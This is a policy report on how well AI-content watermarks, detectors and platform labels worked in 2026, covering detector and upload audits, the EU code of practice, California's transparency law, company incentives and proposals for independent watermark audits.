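In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies and tested the ones they found. The companies were Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia, TikTok and xAI. Each had at least a million monthly users by web traffic estimates, which was the threshold in a new California law that requires public detectors.

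Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its company's generator.

This is a poor result, because recognising its own company's images is a detector's easiest task. But it is hard to tell how poor, since Indicator reserves the results of its 243 tests for paying members. The public can't see which detector was perfect or whether the others missed one image or, say, half of them.

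The count of seven also depends on what qualifies as a "dedicated" detector. A company that marks its images only with Content Credentials may have no detector of its own, although anyone could read its marks with a general C2PA tool. Indicator says the lack of detectors appears to violate current law, but the EU's grace period for older systems also covered this requirement.

Indicator and WITNESS left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos. Anthropic has a public checker for files, *Check if content is made with Claude*.

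#### Have companies fixed the gaps since?

Some detectors were very new when Indicator and WITNESS tested them, and their coverage is still uneven. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the main detectors after the summer. Meta's detector accepts images, audio and video, or a link to a public post. TikTok had quietly opened a preview site that checks images and videos for marks from TikTok, CapCut and other tools from its parent company, ByteDance.

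OpenAI's checker accepts images and audio but not video. EBU Spotlight reports that journalists have tried uploading screenshots from videos instead. This is unlikely to work for a video like the one in the September test, because a screenshot would lose the Content Credentials and the video had no SynthID watermark.

Antipov (2026) reports in an overview, *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя*, that by 9 October files from Midjourney and ElevenLabs could also be checked. These checks may involve reading a file's metadata rather than using a dedicated detector. A repeat of the August test would also have to cover more companies, because California has dropped its threshold of a million users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

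#### Cropped images and Meta's detector

The most informative public test of a single detector is a small one from July. For *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Vyas and Davis (2026) made 40 images with Muse Image, Meta's new generator, each with a watermark that Meta calls Content Seal. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

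Meta's website said the detector could identify cropped images. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Removing more than half of a picture is heavy cropping, but people often do it to focus on one face or fit a vertical screen.

The test used only 40 images, so its results are imprecise. The true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and a detector that misses up to 7% of unaltered images could still have scored perfectly on the originals. The test included no real photographs, so it couldn't measure false positives.

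#### Contradictory answers from Google's detector

Snopes, a fact-checking site, used Google's SynthID watermark to confirm that a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital, covered in tubes, was fake, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The picture had spread on Reddit and X in July, and the watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

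But other checks went wrong. In January The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a picture that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first reported that the picture contained Google's watermark, but in the third check it reported that Google's AI had not made the picture. In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories had a similar problem with a video. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes how Gemini gave a result that contradicted its earlier one for the same file and, under certain conditions, consistently gave both false positives and false negatives.

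The fault may have been in the chatbot rather than the watermark. Gemini users ask the chatbot to run the check, and it describes the result in its own words. Schenk found that it appeared to mix up results within one conversation. A dedicated detector avoids this problem because it reports directly on the uploaded file.

Chatbots can also fail to recognise their own work. ChatGPT couldn't identify a fake image it had made moments earlier, according to The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). That was in March, before OpenAI started adding SynthID to its images.

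In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported possible false positives from Google's detector. The detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The images may have been ordinary photographs, or someone may have retouched them with a Google tool, which would have added a real watermark.

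None of these cases provides an error rate. Journalists check pictures that are already suspicious or politically important, and they are more likely to publish a story when the detector fails. Measuring false positives would require running thousands of unmarked images through the detector, but Google's terms ban automated bulk checks.

#### Text is mostly beyond outside testing

Outsiders can test much less for text, because companies restrict access to their detectors. They can test whether a watermark makes the writing worse, a common complaint about Anthropic's. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that, for prose, the measured effect was no larger than that of asking the same question twice with different random seeds, which affect the words a model picks.

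Claims about detection are harder to check. *Watermarks Without Verification* calls on companies to disclose their watermark configurations and release matched outputs, so that researchers can compare text with and without the watermark. When the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, the public still had no effective way to check text. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of tools.

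### What happens when people post the files

Indicator has audited social platforms twice by posting AI content and recording which posts got a label.

In the first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest, the most successful at labelling images, reached 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

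Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record. They did not dispute the findings, and said labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

For the second audit, in March 2026, a reporter used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares these results with those of the September test, in which Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four platforms and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours:

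| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instagram** | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| **LinkedIn** | 67% | Not tested |
| **Pinterest** | 67% | Not tested |
| **TikTok** | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| **X** | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| **YouTube** | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

#### Missing labels as a compatibility problem

Much of the failure in March came from platforms that could read one company's metadata but not another's. According to IPTC, LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, because it read C2PA metadata but not the IPTC field. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google used, so it labelled content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google.

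This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67% even though they missed different files. If each of the three companies made about a third of the content, a platform that recognised everything from two of them and nothing from the third would score about 67%.

Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field, which OpenAI and Google put inside their C2PA records instead of in the usual place. IPTC recommends that generators put it in both places. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own field, but following its advice would have helped here.

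Google and OpenAI both used the open standard C2PA to mark content, but Pinterest could read only one company's marks because the two companies followed different versions of the specification.

#### What improved by September

Instagram improved the most. C2PA's checker could verify the Content Credentials in 11 files, and Instagram labelled all of them, so it has probably started to read Content Credentials. TikTok and X each labelled only seven of the 11. TikTok recognised both of Gemini's files but neither of OpenAI's, although all four had valid Content Credentials. Gemini was the only generator whose files got a label on every platform.

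Comparing the March and September results directly is risky. The September test used files from ten generators, including some that Indicator didn't try, with only one or two files from each. All the uploads came from one account on each platform within a short time. YouTube's score would have been 75% if it had recognised one more video.

YouTube labelled Luma's video even though the researchers found no machine-readable mark in it. An internal detection system that YouTube introduced in May may have recognised the video from its appearance. Label counts therefore don't directly measure whether platforms read marks.

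Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that the platform failed to find the mark.

Some of the missing labels may also reflect what happened to a file before it reached the platform. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) found in his own tests that just saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping had a similar effect. In the March audit, the results varied with the device the reporter used for the upload.

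#### Marks after the upload

In September the researchers also downloaded their posts again, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were marks that OpenAI's and Google's tools could detect, presumably SynthID watermarks.

TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own metadata to record that it had labelled a post as AI-generated. YouTube did so for some posts. On the other platforms, downloaded files generally did not include the label. The added metadata helps if someone downloads a video from TikTok and posts it elsewhere.

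#### Posts by ordinary users

Upload tests favour platforms because the testers don't try to hide anything. To see what happens with real posts, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for words linked to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and for some words about AI.

They then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand. Two or three people judged each post against the Commission's definition of a deepfake and discussed any disagreements. Among the 400 posts from searches for risky topics, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. The full sample, which also included posts from searches for AI terms, contained 75 deepfakes. Those with an available view count had a median of 160,000 views.

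In the full collection, only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. On Instagram and TikTok, where the researchers could tell who had added the label, about 40% of labels came from the person who posted the content.

The 33% is based on only 43 posts, so the true figure for similar posts could be between about 20% and 47%. The 33% may also be too high because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, and they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They judged five posts with a platform's AI label to be real or uncertain.

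The test doesn't show why the other 29 deepfakes had no label. A researcher who sees only the finished post usually can't tell whether the generator never added a mark, the creator removed it or the platform ignored it.

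## Does signing a code change what companies do?

Signing the EU code has probably changed some details of how companies mark AI content, but there is little evidence that it made many of them start marking it. Most of the best-known image generators added marks before the code existed, and the companies that began watermarking text in 2026 were legally required to.

Three explanations could account for a signatory that marks its content, and they predict different things:

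- **The code caused it.** Signatories should change more than similar companies that didn't sign, especially on points that only the code covers.
- **Companies that already marked were readier to sign.** Signatories should do well, but they should have done well before they signed too.
- **The law caused it.** Signatories and non-signatories should start at about the same time, and mainly in the places and for the types of content that the law covers.

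More than one of these can be true of the same company. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without a code, so the evidence has to come from timing and comparisons between companies.

### Marks that came before the code

OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024, two years before the final code. OpenAI presented its endorsement of the code as part of work it was already doing, and Google described its signature in much the same way. The Maastricht researchers found marks in images from eight of the ten developers they tested in 2025, so the code had little room to increase marking in that group.

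Companies can also shape a code to fit what they already do. OpenAI says it contributed to the drafting, along with hundreds of others. A signatory's practice may match the code partly because the drafters based the code on existing practice.

An early start doesn't rule out the code as a cause, though. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026, a few weeks before the final text, but every draft since December had included both signed metadata and a watermark. A company that expects to sign may start early. OpenAI also had a technical reason to add a watermark, with or without the code, because a watermark can survive when metadata doesn't.

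### Marks that came after signing

Anthropic is the company most likely to have changed because of the code. The Future of Life Institute found no text watermark at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and announced its watermark in August.

But the law also took effect in August, and Anthropic gives the law as its reason. Anthropic also cites the code as the document that requires providers to use methods of marking text. The watermark's worldwide coverage isn't a clear sign of wider commitment either, and it could shrink if Anthropic finds a lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

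*OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its text watermark to the EU by default. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI added the watermark because of European rules. A company that expected a text watermark to attract users would probably have switched it on everywhere.

The regional limit doesn't show whether the code or the law led to the watermark, because both concern the EU market. OpenAI's statements don't settle the question either. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the company's work on marking more types of content, including text, as "consistent with our commitments under the Code". In October, OpenAI described the text watermark as a response to the AI Act. Companies may also choose their explanations to suit the audience, since telling customers that the law requires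 an unpopular feature is easier than defending it as a choice.

The code's influence is easier to see in details that the law leaves open, and its clearest effect so far may be that companies are using one of its exceptions. Article 50(2) doesn't specify who should be able to check text, but the code lets companies limit their text detectors to expert organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, and Anthropic describes its restricted preview as "consistent with our commitments under the EU Code".

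### Companies that mark without signing

If signing made a large difference, signatories should be well ahead of other companies. The small test from September 2026 gives a rough comparison. Three of the ten tools that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tried came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are on the European Commission's list for Section 1. All three tools put machine-readable marks in their files, but so did six of the seven tools from companies not on the list.

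The results for signed metadata were similar. C2PA's public checker could verify Content Credentials from two of the three signatories and four of the seven non-signatories (Adobe, xAI, Runway and the owner of CapCut). Meta was the signatory without them, although it had promised signed metadata.

The test covered only ten tools, so one company can change the result, and older systems still had until December to comply with the EU law. Still, the test shows that signing a code was a poor predictor of whether a popular tool marked its files.

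xAI is a useful case because it apparently began marking images between late 2025 and September 2026. It never signed, so a promise under the code can't explain the change. The new laws are a likelier reason, although xAI may also have followed its competitors.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories could understate the code's effect, because the code can also influence companies that haven't signed. A non-signatory may have to compare its own measures with the code's when it explains its compliance to the authorities, and copying the code's measures is an easy way to prepare for that. Non-signatories also use marking tools that suppliers designed with the code in mind. The code could therefore raise standards across the industry without creating a visible gap between signatories and other companies.

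### Two laws with the same start date

Signatories and non-signatories have the same duty under Article 50(2), so comparing them can at best show what effect signing has beyond that of the law. The law also makes signing more attractive, because complying with the code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act makes the comparison harder still. It was due to start in January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August, the day the EU's marking duty began. The shared date may not be a coincidence, because State Senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the rules, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026).

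The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users that people in California can access. Their providers had to:

- put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and its version, the time of creation, and the individual item
- offer a free public detector for their own content, including a way for other software to use it
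- give users the option of adding a visible label.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a large AI company and far below the EU's maximum fine. Only public authorities can sue for these penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

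The law changed again within two months. SB 1000, an amendment enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed the million-user threshold, so the Act now also covers small providers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also dropped the visible label option and lets companies meet the detector requirement with a third party's tool.

The most important change for shared marks is that the hidden disclosure must now comply with widely recognised industry standards or be interoperable with them. Before the amendment, TechInformed noted that the statute didn't name C2PA and didn't require a provider's detector to cover other providers' content. Companies can still keep separate detectors, but the amended law gives them a reason, apart from the EU code, to use C2PA's metadata.

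California also goes further than the EU code on social networks. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for standard metadata on AI content and show users what it contains. They also can't knowingly strip the metadata if keeping it is technically feasible, whereas the EU code only encourages signatories to preserve it. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) describes another bill, AB 2713, which revises these duties. The bill appears to have become law, since the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures signed.

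If more metadata survives on social networks in 2027, California's law will be a more obvious explanation than the EU code. Detectors for images, audio and video are also hard to credit to the code, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opened or expanded public detectors in 2026, when both laws were about to require them or had just begun to.

California's Act doesn't require marks on text, and the White House commitments didn't either. OpenAI and Anthropic had no text watermark in use in late 2025, and both introduced one once the EU required it. This is the strongest evidence that European rules changed what companies do, although it can't show how much of the change was due to the code.

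#### China's compulsory rules

In China, marking is compulsory and companies have no code to sign. A 2025 national standard applies to text, images, audio, video and virtual environments. The Future of Life Institute describes detailed requirements for visible and audible labels, such as their position, size and voiceover speed.

A legal duty doesn't automatically produce marks that work everywhere. In the September test, for example, C2PA's checker couldn't read the mark from the Chinese video generator Kling. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) add in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that enforcement is uneven even under China's earlier rules on synthetic content, which required audits.

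### Why companies don't want to mark alone

A company that marks its content risks losing some customers to competitors that don't, especially customers who plan to pass the output off as their own. The public gains little from one company's mark, since most AI content still has none.

A simple model shows how this can keep companies waiting for one another. Let *s* be the share of the market that already marks its content, *c* the cost to a company of marking when nobody else does, and *b* the benefit of marking when everybody does. Suppose that the cost falls steadily as more competitors mark, while the benefit rises. Marking then pays if:

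b × s > c × (1 − s), or equivalently s > c / (b + c)

If a company loses three times as much by marking alone as it gains when everyone marks, it benefits from marking only once more than 75% of the market does so. Below that share, companies could have good reason not to start, even if they would all prefer that everyone marked.

A code can raise the share of competitors that a company expects to mark their content. A law lowers the threshold to (c − p) / (b + c) by adding an expected penalty, *p*, for companies that don't mark. In the example, a penalty of twice the benefit would lower the threshold from 75% to 25%.

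The benefit *b* is also larger when one tool can read every company's marks. If each company has its own watermark and detector, marking may be of limited use to the public even if they all do it, and companies have less to gain from joining.

Some companies have more reason to watermark their content than others. Susser and colleagues expect businesses that buy AI services to welcome watermarks, because watermarks help them measure how much their staff use the service. Companies such as Meta and TikTok, which run both a generator and a social network, want to know what is in their own feeds. Incentives are weakest when people use an AI product to make something they will publish or submit elsewhere, such as a student essay, because the provider has little reason to produce evidence that its tool was involved.

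#### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

ChatGPT's text falls into that last group. OpenAI had developed a text watermark by 2024 but kept it out of the product for about two years, reportedly because the company worried about tampering, stigma for non-native English speakers and losing users.

OpenAI added metadata to images in 2024 but held back marking for text. The White House commitments and the Munich accord covered images but not text, so this difference could be evidence that voluntary codes work. But image metadata was also less controversial and put less revenue at risk, since few people would stop using an image generator because of a record that disappears when they take a screenshot.

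Technical progress alone probably does not explain why OpenAI changed its mind about text, since editing still makes its new watermark much harder to detect. The bigger changes were that the EU required marks on text and that large competitors had the same duty. Restricting the detector to experts may also have eased worries about false accusations.

The fear of going first can't be the whole explanation, because Google was already watermarking Gemini's text in 2025. One large competitor doing so was apparently not enough to persuade OpenAI. Under the simple model, we would expect this if the share of the market that marked its text was still below OpenAI's threshold.

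### Is voluntary marking only symbolic?

Whether AI rules should be voluntary or compulsory is still politically contested in the United States. In late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, executives from leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

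Nemecek and colleagues argue against relying on voluntary marking. They say a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark without revealing how it works or letting anybody test it. A weak watermark earns much the same publicity as a strong one and costs less. Opening the detector to outsiders also creates security risks. The likely result is what they call "symbolic compliance", in which each company has a watermark but the public can't rely on it.

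They also point out that voluntary promises depend on politics, citing the rescinded Biden executive order on AI. Companies may hesitate to invest in a system that the next government might not care about.

The researchers' test adds little to this argument. They generated answers to five prompts with an open Google model and SynthID-Text, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewrites. Five prompts are very few, and a summary by another company's model replaces most of the words that carried the watermark. The test shows that rewriting can defeat a text watermark, which few people dispute, but not that companies deliberately chose a weak one.

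The argument about incentives is stronger, and OpenAI's history with text supports it, but it explains image marking less well. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all marked images before any law required them to, and because Adobe uses an open standard, outsiders can check its metadata without special access. Voluntary action can evidently produce useful marks when marking costs companies little and helps them build a reputation for trustworthy content.

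Defenders of codes can reply that legislators are poorly placed to settle technical details. IPTC (2026) points out that no existing solution meets all four of Article 50(2)'s quality requirements, and says the code sets out how signatories can work towards them. Writing one method into law in 2024 could have required companies to use technology that was out of date by 2026.

Codes also give competitors a common plan. The Act applies to each provider separately, but no provider can make detectors work together on its own. Someone has to propose the options and set a date, and the EU code does both. A company has more reason to make its detector compatible with the others if it expects them to do the same.

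This reply is convincing for a code backed by law, but much less so for one without that backing. The early codes had no comparable sanction, and although the White House signatories scored well on marking, they could do so with marks that only they could read. The EU code is better placed because the law already requires companies to do most of the work of marking. Once a company has to build a watermark and a detector, connecting that detector to others is a smaller step.

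A code can also do harm if it makes governments complacent. Susser and colleagues warn that watermarks can look like a quick fix that lets policymakers appear responsive with little effort. Canada's temporary code has outlasted the bill that was supposed to replace it, but there is no good evidence that the code caused the bill to fail.

### Would better promises help?

Researchers who study these codes mostly want commitments that are more precise, better targeted and open to public checks. Wang and colleagues recommended this after scoring the White House signatories, and their case for precision is strong. A promise to "work with industry peers" is hard to break, but a company clearly misses the EU code's 2 February 2027 deadline if it has no interoperability solution in place. The EU code is less precise about error rates, so a company could meet the deadline with a detector that makes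 too many mistakes to be useful.

Lists of signatories would be more informative if only companies that offer generators could sign a promise to mark content, because a longer list would then mean more marked content. Governments could also concentrate on the largest companies. Susser and colleagues argue that persuading a few major providers would put watermarks on a significant fraction of AI content.

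The drawback is that the largest companies already perform best. A promise to build watermarks into the models, as the Maastricht researchers recommend, would also cover many of the smaller products that reuse those models.

Public checks are the most valuable of these reforms and the hardest to arrange. Nemecek and colleagues propose a system with three layers:

1. **Technical requirements.** Every company would run its watermark through the same set of alterations, such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing. A public registry would list the results, including false positives. NIST, the US standards agency, could certify them, while a faster-moving group maintained the tests.
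2. **Audits.** Independent testers would submit content to the detector and record its answers without seeing the company's key or code.
3. **Enforcement.** Regulators would act on the results, so that a company couldn't ignore a bad one.

The researchers suggest limiting the number of queries or letting auditors run a sealed copy, to stop attackers from using this access to learn how to evade a detector. A company could also keep its settings private at first but publish a cryptographic hash of them, so that auditors could later confirm it hadn't changed them.

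California may soon have some of the institutions needed to audit watermarks. WilmerHale reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, make it the third state with an officially recognised framework for AI audits. One creates a register of AI auditors, and the other provides for organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. Neither law appears to require watermark audits, but a future code could ask signatories to use a registered auditor.

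A full audit system would take years to build and could be expensive for small companies. Governments could start with the largest providers, which already have detectors for images, audio and video. The providers' terms could allow approved researchers to run thousands of marked and unmarked files through those detectors and publish the error rates. Google would have to lift its ban on bulk checks for this to happen.
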